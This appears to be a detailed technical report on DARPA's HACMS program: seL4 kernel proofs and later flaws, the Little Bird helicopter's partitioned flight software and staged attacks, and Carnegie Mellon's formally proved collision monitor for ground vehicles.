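| 64-bit x86, no virtual machines | Proof down to the executable specification; C code unfinished | Functional correctness |
| Several processor cores | None | None; work under way |
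| Real-time scheduling extension | None | Functional correctness on RISC-V; work under way on Arm |

The quadcopter used 32-bit Arm with virtual machines. Its mission computer was an Odroid-XU in Phase 2 and, after that board was no longer sold, a computer based on Nvidia's Tegra K1 in Phase 3. The Tegra K1 with virtual machines is one of the configurations that now have a functional correctness proof. In 2017, Rockwell Collins reported that the proof for this kernel version was complete but did not say when it was finished, so it is unclear whether it was ready before a particular flight. Rockwell Collins also did not specify in its account of the verification which processor version the Little Bird used.

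For the version with virtual machines, the team had proved that the kernel followed its specification, but not that this specification kept partitions apart. The integrity and confidentiality theorems covered only the version without virtual machines. Much of the kernel was the same in both, so it was reasonable to expect the theorems to hold for the other version too, but this was an engineering judgement. Resolute's rule about seL4 did not distinguish between the two versions.

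Proofcraft closed this gap for 64-bit Arm with a confidentiality proof announced on 21 August 2026. It had already proved functional correctness in 2024 and integrity in 2025. The 64-bit Arm version is the first with virtual machine support to have all three proofs. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2021) announced the confidentiality proof for RISC-V in December 2021, for a version without virtual machsupport. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists binary correctness for 64-bit RISC-V and 32-bit Arm.

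The proofs also depend on the board and the kernel's build settings. For example, the verified Tegra K1 build has no floating-point support, so a team that turns on floating-point support is using an unverified kernel. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) describes work under a later DARPA program, PROVERS, to extend the proofs to more hardware.

None of the proofs covers a single kernel managing several cores. Proofcraft is instead working on a "multikernel", in which each core runs its own instance of seL4, so that each instance stays close to the verified single-core kernel.

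The real-time extension matters for contracts with deadlines, because isolating memory does not stop one program from taking too much processor time. The extension gives each task a budget of processor time for each period. Heiser's example is a network driver that may run for 2 microseconds in every 10, which limits it to 20% of the processor whatever it does. A control loop that needs 20 milliseconds in every 100 can still finish on time. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for this extension on RISC-V in June 2026, nine years after HACMS ended.

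Whether a task meets its deadline also depends on how long the kernel can delay it. seL4 turns off interrupts while it runs, so an urgent task may have to wait for the longest kernel operation to finish. During HACMS, Data61 calculated an upper limit of 1 millisecond on this delay for a 572 MHz ARM11 processor, provided that no long operations ran after start-up. The limit was not guaranteed for the quadcopter's newer processors, because Arm had stopped publishing the detailed instruction timings the analysis needed. Heiser reported that researchers had recently repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V processors.

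### Flaws found since

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since it completed the first proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and code that relies on assumptions about the hardware. This is the developers' own record, but it is based on regular testing and more than a decade of use, and their release notes describe serious failures outside the proofs.

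Several of these involved virtual machines. seL4 (2024) fixed a null-pointer error that could crash the kernel on multicore Arm systems with virtual machines. seL4 (2025) fixed another crash, on x86, present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0. Neither configuration had a proof.

A more serious flaw on x86 followed in July 2026. Each virtual machine on seL4 has a monitor, an ordinary program that emulates hardware for the guest operating system. seL4 (2026) disclosed that a malicious monitor and its guest could together make the kernel run code of their choice. HACMS treated most of the monitor as untrusted because the kernel was supposed to contain it. The flaw defeated this kind of containment, but only on unverified x86 versions, so it did not affect the quadcopter's Arm kernel.

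Two other flaws disclosed in July did affect verified configurations, both in parts that the proofs assume to be correct. On 32-bit Arm without virtual machines, the kernel could perform cache maintenance on a page of memory that was no longer in use, and crash the whole system. CAmkES does not give components the capabilities they would need to trigger the crash. In March 2026, Heiser had written that seL4's verification ruled out kernel crashes, but this flaw shows that the claim holds only if the proofs' assumptions are true.

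The other flaw involved a register that holds the result of an address lookup. On Arm with virtual machines, the kernel did not save and restore this register properly when switching between guests, so one guest operating system could, with precise timing, overwrite a value that another was about to read. The project rated the severity as medium. The flaw affected all earlier 32-bit Arm versions with virtual machines, including the kind that Data61 developed for HACMS, and left a path between partitions for about a decade. The functional correctness proof was correct, but the register was missing from a small piece of code that had not been verified.

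Proof work on the real-time extension uncovered some of the problems fixed in that release. For the next release, version 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. The seL4 project thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues fixed, but did not say whether AI tools had found them.

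## The Little Bird helicopter: protecting flight software from unverified code

The Little Bird was a harder case than the quadcopter, because Boeing already had working software and could replace only part of it. The aircraft is a modified MD 530F, a single-turbine helicopter 32 feet long. It first flew with nobody aboard on 30 June 2006, staying up for 20 minutes and landing within six inches of the planned spot (DefenceTalk, 2006). For HACMS it carried a safety pilot who could override the autonomous system at any time, so Boeing could try new software in flight without relying on it for safety.

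The mission computer originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. This software translated messages from ground stations into the helicopter's own format and managed a visible and infrared camera. It had no protection between components, so malware in one could reach the others. The flight computer ran 20,000 lines of C in a single loop, 50 times a second. During the program, Boeing moved this code to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, and the code grew to about 40,000 lines.

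### The retrofit

In Phase 1, the team modelled the system in AADL and ran all of the old mission software, together with its Linux, in one virtual machine on seL4. Boeing had to replace the mission computer's Pentium-M processor, which lacked the virtualisation support that seL4 needs, with an Intel Core i7. Klein, Andronick and colleagues note in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that this step adds no security by itself, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can still reach everything inside it. But once the old system runs on seL4, engineers can split it up and move its functions out of the virtual machine.

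They began to do so in Phase 2. Boeing divided the mission software into a flight part, which handles waypoints and communicates with the flight computer, and a camera part. It rewrote the more critical flight part in Ivory. The camera part stayed largely unchanged and ran in a Linux virtual machine, and the data recorder ran in another. Boeing lacked the resources to rewrite everything, but the old code was also useful for demonstrations because the Red Team could start its attacks from the two virtual machines.

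The team also placed two new components between the radio link and the rest of the mission software. One authenticates messages using the same method as the quadcopter, and the other checks whether a ground station has the authority to give a particular command. To avoid changing the ground station's software, Boeing put a matching authentication program between the station and its radio.

Ivory has neither objects nor dynamic memory, so Boeing's engineers first rewrote the old C++ without them. After that, the translation was fairly direct.

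Phase 3 extended the work to the flight computer. Its main task handles input and output, runs an outer control loop that guides the aircraft along its waypoints, and calls an inner loop that carries out the outer loop's commands. Boeing rewrote the input/output code and the outer loop in Ivory but kept the inner loop in C. An attacker could reach the inner loop only through the rewritten parts. However, the flight software's three threads share a single component, so the architecture model has no boundary to protect the Ivory code from an error in the C code.

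The flight computer kept VxWorks because seL4 did not support its PowerPC processor. Cofer and colleagues considered an unverified operating system acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, isolates the flight computer from the outside world. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the mission computer and the link between the two computers working correctly. The AADL model included this Ethernet link, but Trusted Build did not generate the code for it. Rockwell Collins acknowledged that its correctness was "entirely up to the user".

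VxWorks also brought back null pointers, a hazard that Ivory was designed to exclude. Many VxWorks functions expect a null pointer when an argument has no value. Because Ivory has no null pointers, Boeing's engineers passed the integer 0 instead, which the underlying C code treats as a null pointer.

The team tested one new flight-computer component only in simulation because it judged that demonstrating a compromised version near the ground was too risky, even with a safety pilot. The component determines whether the helicopter is on the ground, which affects how strongly the control system responds. If the software wrongly detects a landing while the helicopter is airborne, the responses are too weak to keep the aircraft stable. Carnegie Mellon University and the company SpiralGen had developed the Spiral tool, which generates such code through formally verified transformations. In Boeing's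 simulator, the generated version withstood an attack that induced a floating-point error.

### Which ground station may command what

The Little Bird communicates with ground stations through STANAG 4586, a NATO protocol designed to let any compliant station control any compliant unmanned aircraft. The protocol defines five "levels of interoperability", or control levels.

| Level | What the ground station may do | Number of stations |
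|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive payload data indirectly | Any number |
| 2 | Receive data directly from the aircraft | Any number |
| 3 | Control the payload, such as the camera | At most one |
| 4 | Navigate the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | Exactly one at level 4 or 5 |
| 5 | Navigate the aircraft, including launch and recovery | Exactly one at level 4 or 5 |

The baseline security assessment found that these rules set no limit on the number of stations at level 2, so the aircraft could use all its radio bandwidth to send them data.

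The SMACCM team used AGREE to check whether the mission software enforced the control levels. It modelled five components:

| Component | Task | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| authin | Decrypts and authenticates incoming messages | Sends a message only after receiving one; the fields of a control request are in their valid ranges |
| loi | Keeps track of the control level and routes messages | Assumes valid control requests; forwards a message only if the current level permits its type |
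| input | Interprets commands and sets the flight mode | Accepts every route it receives; changes mode only under stated conditions |
| fcc | Exchanges data with the flight computer | Empty |
| authout | Sends messages to the ground | Empty |

STANAG 4586 gives each type of message a number, and the team treated 800 to 999 as navigation commands. The system guarantee for these commands is:

message reaches input ∧ 800 ≤ message number < 1000 ⇒ control level ≥ 4

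It follows from the contracts in three steps:

1. authin guarantees that control requests have valid fields, such as a requested level from 1 to 5. This satisfies the only assumption in loi's contract.
2. loi guarantees that it forwards messages numbered 800 to 999 only at level 4 or 5.
3. An assertion written by the team makes the message number at input equal to the number that loi checked.

The guarantee compares the message with the control level when loi finishes and forwards it, so a later change of level cannot violate the guarantee.

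This result is useful but narrow. The routing rule checks the current level and the message number but not which station sent the message, so if one station holds level 4, the guarantee does not rule out a navigation command from another. The team also left out Boeing's search of a list of pre-authorised stations, although Rockwell Collins thought it would be easy to add. The contract for authin does not require forwarded messages to be authentic, so their authenticity needs a separate argument about the encryption.

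Under another guarantee, as Rockwell Collins describes it, the aircraft acts within 200 milliseconds on a control request that arrives while the level is 3. But in the published contract, the level starts at 0, returns to 0 when a station gives up control, and otherwise changes only when a station requests a level above 3, so it can be 0, 4 or 5 but never 3. If the guarantee matches its description, its condition never arises, and AGREE would prove it for any deadline.

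### Scheduling by hand

The team had to write the scheduling constraints for these components itself. Each component in the model has a clock that rises when the component starts and falls when it finishes. The component's inputs stay fixed while it runs, and its state can change when it finishes. The main constraints were:

- authin runs at a fixed interval that matches the expected rate of incoming messages, while input and fcc run every 100 milliseconds.
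- loi starts when authin or input finishes and has sent it a message. authout starts when loi finishes and has sent it one.
- Every component finishes 10 to 50 microseconds after it starts.

The last constraint follows the pattern "whenever A occurs, B occurs during an interval". *On Implementing Real-time Specification Patterns Using Observers* (Backes, Whalen and colleagues, 2016) defines this pattern precisely. If A occurs at time t and the interval runs from l to h, B must occur between t + l and t + h. The definition allows B to occur earlier as well, so on the Little Bird, loi could have finished too soon, started again and finished a second time within the permitted interval. The team had to add a constraint that keeps its clock high for the first 10 microseconds.

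Backes and colleagues proved that a model checker can determine exactly whether a system satisfies this pattern. Using the pattern as an assumption, as AGREE must when it relies on a component's contract, is harder. A may occur any number of times before the first B is due, but the model has only a fixed number of variables to record these occurrences. Backes and colleagues conjectured that an exact encoding was impossible and chose a more pragmatic one.

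The Little Bird's constraints also allow components to run simultaneously, although the software runs on a single processor. This simplification is safe because it adds possible behaviours to the model without removing any real ones, so a guarantee that holds for every behaviour in the model also holds for the real system.

### Four strong assumptions

Other simplifications could remove real behaviours, and Rockwell Collins was open about them:

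| Modelling assumption | The team's assessment | Why the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| A thread produces no output until it finishes | "Bad in general" | It considered that each modelled component produces only one output per run |
| Threads do not interrupt one another | False, since threads of equal priority take turns | Running times are far shorter than the periods between runs |
| The software converts messages to and from arrays correctly | Not verified | AGREE has difficulty reasoning about the arrays |
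| A new message overwrites an earlier unread one | False, since the real system queues messages | AGREE has no good way to model queues |

The reason given for the first assumption conflicts with loi's contract, which requires loi to produce two outputs for each approved message numbered 800 to 899: the forwarded message and an acknowledgement. This does not undermine the navigation guarantee, because these messages leave the control level unchanged.

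To justify the second assumption, Rockwell Collins proposed checking whether the guarantees still hold when each component's maximum running time is set to the sum of all the threads' maximum times. If they do, they should also hold for the real software. The company did not report a result. The deadline guarantee depends on timing much more than the navigation guarantee does.

The team expected that a station with the right control level could always upload a route, but AGREE found a counterexample caused by the fourth assumption. In it, loi forwards the route to input, then sends another message to authout before input has run. In the model, this second message erases the notification that a route is waiting, so input never reads the route. The real software has queues, so this failure may not occur there. But queues also allow behaviours that the model leaves out, such as a command waiting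 behind others while the control level changes.

Another counterexample concerned "manual waypoint" mode, which the team thought the helicopter could enter only at level 4 or 5. In AGREE's scenario, `loi` forwards a command for this mode at level 4. Before `input` finishes processing it, the station gives up control and the level falls to 0, so the helicopter changes mode at level 0. Rockwell Collins suspected that the requirement was wrong, because it should depend on the level at which the command arrived. Findings like this are a good reason to formalise requirements, even when no proof results.

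AGREE proved only two of four further guarantees about flight modes, because the team did not have a complete description of the mode logic.

### Discharging the component contracts

AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts, so engineers have to prove or test this separately. They can make mistakes when they translate a contract by hand into a property for the component's code. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that automatically translates the contract into the language developers use for the component. Rockwell Collins described the tool as working with Simulink, a graphical modelling environment, and suggested a similar approach for other languages.

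The Little Bird's critical components were written in Ivory. Rockwell Collins does not report a proof that the Ivory code for loi or authin meets its AGREE contract. Klein and colleagues wrote that Ivory gives assurance of robustness and freedom from crashes, but not high assurance of functional correctness without further verification. A memory-safe version of loi could still apply the wrong rule to a message. The navigation guarantee therefore depends on ordinary development and testing of the code that decides whether to forward a command.

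### The geofence

Even a command from an authorised station can send the helicopter somewhere it should not go. Boeing therefore gave the mission computer a geofence, a two-dimensional rectangle that the helicopter must stay inside.

The software enforces the fence in two ways. When a ground station uploads a route, the software checks the waypoints and rejects any route that would cross the fence. During flight, it checks the helicopter's position and velocity, and if the helicopter is about to cross the fence, the software makes it loiter inside. The second check is necessary because some flight modes do not use an uploaded route. In autopilot mode, the ground station directly specifies heading, airspeed and altitude. In "slave-to-sensor" mode, the helicopter circles the point on the ground where the camera is aimed.

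The geofence limits the damage from bad input without determining whether the input is malicious, but it depends on correct position data from the flight computer's sensors. None of the AGREE guarantees that Rockwell Collins lists covers the geofence, so the evidence for it comes from tests.

### The flights and the staged attacks

The first demonstration flight took place at Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, on 24 July 2015, three days after a check flight. It used the Phase 2 software and included no attack. It was meant to show that the helicopter still flew as expected and to prepare for the Air Force's approval of the final flight.

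On 9 February 2017, the helicopter flew with the Phase 3 software, and the team staged two attacks. Both fell outside the program's original threat model of a remote attacker without physical access.

The first attack came through a USB port. The helicopter normally records flight data on a USB drive, which the Red Team replaced with a Raspberry Pi Zero, a very small computer. The device posed as a keyboard and typed commands to stow the camera. According to Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, the helicopter can use the camera for guidance, so without it the crew has to abort the mission (McKenna, 2017, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*).

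The attack worked on the original software, but on the new software the malware could not get beyond the data recorder's partition. seL4's isolation was essential to this result. Containment also depended on the camera software not accepting harmful commands from the recorder's partition, because the design included a message channel between the two.

The second attack simulated camera software that a supplier had compromised. Boeing altered its own camera code so that, in slave-to-sensor mode, it always reported a point near Sawick Mountain, just outside the geofence. Isolation could not stop this attack, because the camera partition was allowed to send such coordinates. The geofence had to detect the helicopter approaching the boundary and make it loiter. Before the attack, the ground operator was also to upload a route across the geofence, to show that the software would reject it.

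Cofer and colleagues reported that the new software thwarted both attacks. DARPA's *HACMS*, an online case study, adds that the test pilots noticed no difference in performance from the old system. The staged attacks show that the defences worked in two chosen scenarios, but not how the helicopter would fare against attackers free to look for other weaknesses. The Red Team's separate assessments were meant to test that.

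### What Boeing's engineers learned

HACMS also aimed to test whether people other than the inventors could use the tools. Engineers from Boeing's research division and defence business did most of the work. They had extensive help from the tools' developers, so the result does not show that another company could have done the same without such help.

To the engineers, Ivory looked like a subset of C with some useful features missing, such as a complete "for" loop. The missing features made old code harder to port and left more room for logic errors. Each array size needed its own index type, which encouraged engineers to copy and paste definitions. They also had to write Ivory descriptions of every C library function they used and update them by hand.

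The tools did not work well together either. Trusted Build required the names of the C functions that Ivory would generate for each component, so engineers had to design the architecture, write the components, generate the C code, extract the names, and then go back to update the model.

In Phase 3, compilation time seemed to increase exponentially as the Ivory code grew. Recompiling after a change to certain files took more than 10 minutes, and rebuilding the whole system could take more than 20. Part of the delay came from CAmkES, which declares memory in 4-kilobyte blocks and slowed down when a component reserved a lot of memory for waypoints.

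Debugging was difficult because much of the running code came from generators. An engineer had to understand a fault in the generated C and then trace it back to the Ivory code or the architecture model. Memory isolation also complicated debugging, and authentication made it difficult to restart only part of the system. Boeing concluded that wider use would require better documentation, training and libraries, along with support for military certification.

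### The strength of the evidence

The mission computer's kernel had weaker proofs than the quadcopter's. The Little Bird used an Intel processor, and Data61's proof for 64-bit Intel still had gaps at the level of the C code when the project ended. DARPA nevertheless wrote that attackers in the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain there. The tests support the claim that the attackers did not escape, but the available proofs did not guarantee that they couldn't. In July 2026, the seL4 project disclosed a flaw in its Intel virtual machine support, which shows that this gap matters in practice.

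The team also had no single proof that covered the whole aircraft. Cofer told McKenna that the team had proved its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. Klein and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the connection between their proofs and the high-level security analysis remained informal.

| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Navigation messages pass loi only at level 4 or 5, in a five-component model | The requirements, through counterexamples | Scheduling constraints and correct message conversion |
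| Components | Type safety for a model of Ivory | Geofence and flight functions | loi and authin meet their contracts |
| Platform | Part of the correctness proof for 64-bit Intel seL4 | Containment of the USB malware | The rest of the Intel kernel; VxWorks |
| Build | Message queues between some seL4 components | The integrated system in flight | The handmade network link between the computers |
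| Environment | Nothing | Two staged attacks | Correct hardware, secret keys, a trusted ground station |

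## The HACMS ground vehicles: a proved collision monitor and its model of braking

The evidence for the Little Bird's geofence came only from tests. For the HACMS ground vehicles, a team led by Carnegie Mellon University set out to prove that a similar check would prevent collisions. This kind of proof has to cover the vehicle's motion as well as its software, so it depends on physical quantities such as braking strength.

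### The vehicles and the new question

The main test vehicle was the Landshark, a small military robot from Black-I Robotics. According to AFCEA, an American association for military communications, it was usually used for border patrol and mine-clearing exercises. The team also used a car. The project's final report, Carnegie Mellon University's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017), describes it only as "American-built".

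Fisher explained in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers took on more vehicles in the program's last phase to show that the results were not limited to the quadcopter and the Little Bird. The ground vehicles were the Army's GVR-Bot robot and a Heavy Equipment Transporter, a large truck fitted with the Army's self-driving system. According to *SMACCM*, a project page from the seL4 research group Trustworthy Systems, the company HRL led this work and both vehicles ran software based on seL4. HRL's team wanted to let non-experts combine components of different quality while protecting the better ones from the rest.

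Hijacking was still a concern for these vehicles. Fisher and colleagues describe how researchers showed in 2010 that anyone connected to a car's internal network could replace the software on any of its computers. Carnegie Mellon instead asked whether the vehicle would hit something even if whoever was driving it wanted it to. Unlike the quadcopter, which obeyed any authorised command, the ground vehicles had a collision monitor that was meant to overrule even the operator.

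### A model of software and motion

Carnegie Mellon began with a model of a robot and an obstacle on flat ground. It is a hybrid model, meaning that it combines the separate decisions of a computer with continuous physical motion. The robot follows the dynamic window approach, an established method in which it drives along a series of circular arcs and considers only speeds from which it can still stop in time. The model repeats three steps:

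1. The obstacle chooses any direction and any speed up to a stated maximum. It may change both abruptly.
2. The robot's controller chooses what to do. It may always brake as hard as possible, and it may stay put if it has already stopped. It may choose a new acceleration and a new curve only if the obstacle is far enough away.
3. The robot and the obstacle move according to differential equations until the controller runs again.

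The model does not specify which permitted option the controller takes, so a proof about the model covers every controller that keeps to those options, however badly written. This generality later made the same idea attractive for guarding neural networks.

### Passive safety and the required distance

No robot can prevent a moving obstacle from running into it. Carnegie Mellon therefore aimed for passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. With v for the robot's speed and p for the positions of the robot and the obstacle, the property is:

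v ≠ 0 ⇒ p(robot) ≠ p(obstacle)

A passively safe robot may still stop in front of something that has no time to avoid it, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). They also proved a stronger property, "passive friendly safety", which leaves the obstacle enough room to react and brake. The HACMS monitor uses the weaker property, passive safety.

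To preserve passive safety, the controller may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies:

d > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | The robot's current speed |
| b | The deceleration its brakes provide |
| A | Its maximum acceleration |
| ε | The longest time between two decisions by the controller |
| V | The obstacle's maximum speed |

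The formula describes the worst case, in which the controller decides to accelerate just before it should have braked. The robot then accelerates for ε seconds, covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. It needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Adding these two distances gives all the terms without V. The whole manoeuvre takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds, during which the obstacle may be approaching at speed V, and this accounts for the remaining terms. (Carnegie Mellon's description of the model omits the square on ε, but its monitor has the correct formula.)

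As an illustration, with values that are not the Landshark's, take a robot travelling at 5 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². Its controller runs at least every 0.02 seconds, and the obstacle is stationary. The required distance is:

25/8 + 0 + 1.5 × (0.0004 + 0.1) ≈ 3.28 m

Braking accounts for 3.125 m of the required distance, so the result depends far more on b than on the computer's speed. If the obstacle could move at 1 m/s, the required distance would rise to about 4.56 m.

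The model treats the robot as a point, so engineers must enlarge each obstacle to allow for the robot's actual shape. It also replaces the straight-line distance with the larger of the distances along the two coordinate axes. This simplifies the proof and can only make the robot more cautious.

### The proof in KeYmaera

Mitsch and colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid models, to prove that every possible run of the model is passively safe if the robot starts at rest, has working brakes and meets the model's other conditions. Carnegie Mellon's HACMS tool chain uses KeYmaera's successor, KeYmaera X.

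The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. While the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle must stay above v²/(2b) + Vv/b, the room it needs to stop safely if it brakes immediately. During braking, the required distance falls at a rate of v + V, and the gap to the obstacle can't close faster than that. A robot that has enough room when it starts to brake therefore has enough until it stops.

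The researchers had to supply the invariants, but KeYmaera automated about 85% of the proof steps. They also proved that robots in related models can make progress, for example by reaching a waypoint, because a robot that never moves would also satisfy passive safety.

The theorem leaves b as a symbol and holds for any positive value. This makes it reusable, but the proof provides no evidence that a particular number describes a particular robot's brakes. In contract terms, the monitor guarantees passive safety on the assumption that b, V and the other values are correct.

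### ModelPlex: from the model to a monitor

The real controller is an ordinary program that nobody has proved to follow the model. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, therefore derives a runtime monitor from the model, together with a proof that the monitor's condition is correct. The monitor compares the values before and after each decision and checks whether the model permits the change. In simplified form, its condition is:

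obstacle speed ≤ V ∧ timer reset ∧ (full braking ∨ staying stopped ∨ safe acceleration)

For "safe acceleration", the chosen acceleration must lie between −b and A, the steering must fit the current speed, and the distance must satisfy the formula above. Full braking needs no distance check because the model allows it at any time. If the controller's decision fails the test, the vehicle makes an emergency stop.

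This arrangement lets engineers keep a complicated controller without verifying it, because they need to trust only the monitor, the brakes and the path between them. An attacker who switched off the monitor would remove the protection, so Carnegie Mellon presented the method as an addition to encryption and access controls.

### SPIRAL: from a formula to code

ModelPlex produces a formula over real numbers, which a programmer could still get wrong when turning it into code. Carnegie Mellon generated the code with SPIRAL, the tool that also produced the Little Bird's landing detector. Once A, b, ε and V are fixed, the required distance is just a quadratic function of speed. For the illustrative robot with a stationary obstacle, it is:

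0.125v² + 0.03v + 0.0006

SPIRAL converts the comparison between this value and the measured distance into C code through a series of small steps. Each step replaces an expression with an equivalent one that is closer to a program.

Rounding needs separate treatment because a processor stores numbers with limited precision, and a tiny error could make a distance that is slightly too short appear long enough. SPIRAL therefore represents each number as an interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up so that the true value always lies inside. Suppose the required distance is between 3.2755 and 3.2757 m and the measured distance is between 3.2756 and 3.2758 m. The intervals overlap, so the comparison returns "unknown", which the vehicle has to treat as unsafe. Even with this extra work, the generated monitor ran in about 100 processor cycles on a 3.6 GHz desktop processor, or under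 30 billionths of a second.

The evidence for this stage is weaker than for the theorem about motion. The code is correct only if SPIRAL's rewriting rules are correct, and Carnegie Mellon had not finished its machine-checked account of them in the proof assistant Coq when the project ended. *High-Assurance SPIRAL*, an article by project researchers Franchetti, Low and colleagues, sets out an end-to-end argument that combines Coq proofs, records of the rewriting steps and translation validation, which checks the output of a translation against its input.

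The formula requires the distance to be greater than the limit, but the intermediate code in the final report also accepts a distance equal to it. This difference has no practical importance for a robot with real sensors, but it shows why a complete proof would be useful. The fastest version of the monitor used special instructions through Intel's compiler. The verified compiler CompCert would have needed support for such instructions to produce similar code.

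### When the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose that the illustrative robot drives onto wet ground, where it can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of 4. From 5 m/s, it now needs 25/4 = 6.25 m to stop, but the monitor still lets it continue until the obstacle is about 3.28 m away. If it starts to brake there, its speed at the obstacle is:

√(25 − 2 × 2 × 3.28) ≈ 3.45 m/s

The vehicle hits the obstacle with almost half its original kinetic energy. The collision happens because one number in the environment assumption was wrong, even though the theorem is still true and the code may be perfect.

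The monitor described above would not detect the weaker braking, because it checks whether the controller has commanded braking but not how quickly the robot slows down. A ModelPlex monitor that also compares measured motion with the model's differential equations could detect it. Over 0.02 seconds, the robot should lose 0.08 m/s but would lose only 0.04 m/s, and a sufficiently precise speed sensor would soon reveal the difference.

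By then, however, the robot is already braking as hard as it can, and braking is the monitor's only response to a violation. Detection helps much more if it happens during an earlier stop with room to spare, because the software could reduce b to 2 m/s² and require about 6.45 m from then on. Steering around the obstacle could be another fallback, but it would need its own proof, and wet ground may weaken steering too.

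Engineers can also plan for weak brakes. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting b to the brakes' minimum specification or to the deceleration that the current terrain allows. They also proved a version of the theorem in which the robot may have its full acceleration but only a stated fraction of its braking. With a fraction of one half, the illustrative robot has to keep 6.45 m away even on dry ground, nearly twice the original distance. This reduces performance considerably, and the engineers still have to know how weak the brakes can get. The monitor formula in Carnegie Mellon's report doesn't include this factor. One of the Red Team's findings also concerned deceleration.

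### The demonstrations and the false GPS signals

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated the monitor on the Landshark and the car at the end of Phases 1 and 2. A malicious operator tried to drive into an obstacle, and the monitor was supposed to stop the vehicle. In the Landshark demonstration, the monitor triggered an emergency stop before the robot reached the obstacle.

An attacker then sent the Landshark false GPS signals, so its software got the robot's position wrong. The monitor calculated the distance from that position, and the robot ran over a cone. As with the weak brakes, the monitor worked correctly, but its inputs did not match the real situation.

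The team's defence compared movement readings from GPS with those from the wheel encoders, which measure how far the wheels have turned. The two never agree exactly, so the software uses a statistical model of their normal differences to test whether the average difference over a period is too large to be ordinary noise. If so, the vehicle brakes. The software tests periods of several lengths because short ones reveal sudden jumps and long ones reveal small, persistent errors. With this check, the Landshark detected the false signals and stopped safely in front of the obstacle.

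Detection time depends on the size of the error. Carnegie Mellon measured this on its CoBots, a group of indoor service robots, by making one of a robot's four wheel encoders report too little movement.

| Movement missing from the encoder's reports | Average time to detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 s |
| 40% | 5.5 s |
| 30% | 7.2 s |
| 20% | 15.2 s |
| 10% | 49.7 s |
| 5% | 396.2 s |

At 5 m/s, a vehicle would travel 14 m in 2.8 seconds and about 250 m in 49.7 seconds. These times do not apply directly to GPS on the Landshark, where a sudden jump should be easier to detect. But they suggest that an attacker who shifts the apparent position gradually could cause a collision before the statistical test detects the shift.

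The demonstrations also used a second kind of detector, which works with sets of possible positions and speeds. It starts from a known state and calculates everywhere the vehicle could be, given its maximum acceleration. Suppose this puts the vehicle between 99 and 101 m along a road, and GPS is accurate to within 2 m. A GPS reading of 110 m would put the vehicle between 108 and 112 m, which it could not have reached, so the detector reports an attack. A reading of 102 m would put it between 100 and 104 m, which overlaps the predicted range, so the detector accepts the reading and narrows the position to between 100 and 101 m.

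Carnegie Mellon showed that this method never raises a false alarm if its limits on acceleration and sensor noise are correct. The method also catches every attack that any detector with the same information and no false alarms could catch. Some attacks are still undetectable because their false readings are consistent with both the vehicle's physics and normal sensor noise.

### How many sensors the attacker controls

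Comparing GPS with the wheel encoders assumes that the attacker has not compromised both, since someone who falsifies them consistently can pass the test. When the two disagree, the comparison cannot show which is false, so the Landshark simply stopped. Stopping is sensible for a robot approaching a cone, but it lets anyone who can send false GPS signals halt the vehicle at will.

A vehicle with more sensors may be able to keep going. Suppose three sensors each give a range of possible values for the same quantity, and at most one range misses the true value. The other two ranges both contain it, so it must lie where at least two ranges overlap. If two ranges are wrong, they can overlap around a wrong value, which this method would then accept. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, study this kind of problem, in which an attacker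 controls only some of the sensors. Bezzo, Weimer and colleagues (2014), in *Attack Resilient State Estimation for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, also rely on redundant measurements and use a vehicle's cruise control as their case study.

Carnegie Mellon tried to make it harder for an attacker to falsify measurements consistently by comparing very different kinds of measurement. It estimated a car's speed from microphone recordings with over 99% accuracy. On the Landshark, software used the reported angles of the camera, turret and paintball gun to draw a simple picture of what the camera should see, then compared it with the real image. An attacker would have to falsify both the angles and the image so that they matched. This is harder than changing a single GPS reading, but the defence still depends on some of the information being genuine.

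### Proofs, tests and assumptions

HRL and Boeing later used the tool chain to prove their own algorithms and generate their own code, and the ground team showed the Army truck at the final HACMS demonstration in Sterling, Virginia, in April 2017. This is good evidence that people outside Carnegie Mellon could use the tools. The demonstrations provide much less evidence about the braking model, because Carnegie Mellon's account of them gives no speeds or measured stopping distances.

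| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The monitor's condition follows from the model | Emergency stops in demonstrations | No command can bypass the monitor |
| Components | Passive safety for every controller that follows the model | Detection of sensor errors | The brakes carry out the monitor's command |
| Platform | Parts of seL4, used on the Army vehicles | The integrated vehicles | The monitor runs on time and attackers cannot alter it |
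| Build | Some of SPIRAL's rewriting rules | The generated code | The remaining rules and the C compiler |
| Environment | Nothing | Selected attacks with false GPS signals | The values of b and V, flat ground, enough honest sensors |

Researchers have since strengthened the link between the model and the running program. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool chain that produces formal proofs down to machine code. VeriPhy's guarantees still do not fully hold when sensors or actuators are faulty, or when the vehicle's motion departs from the physical model.

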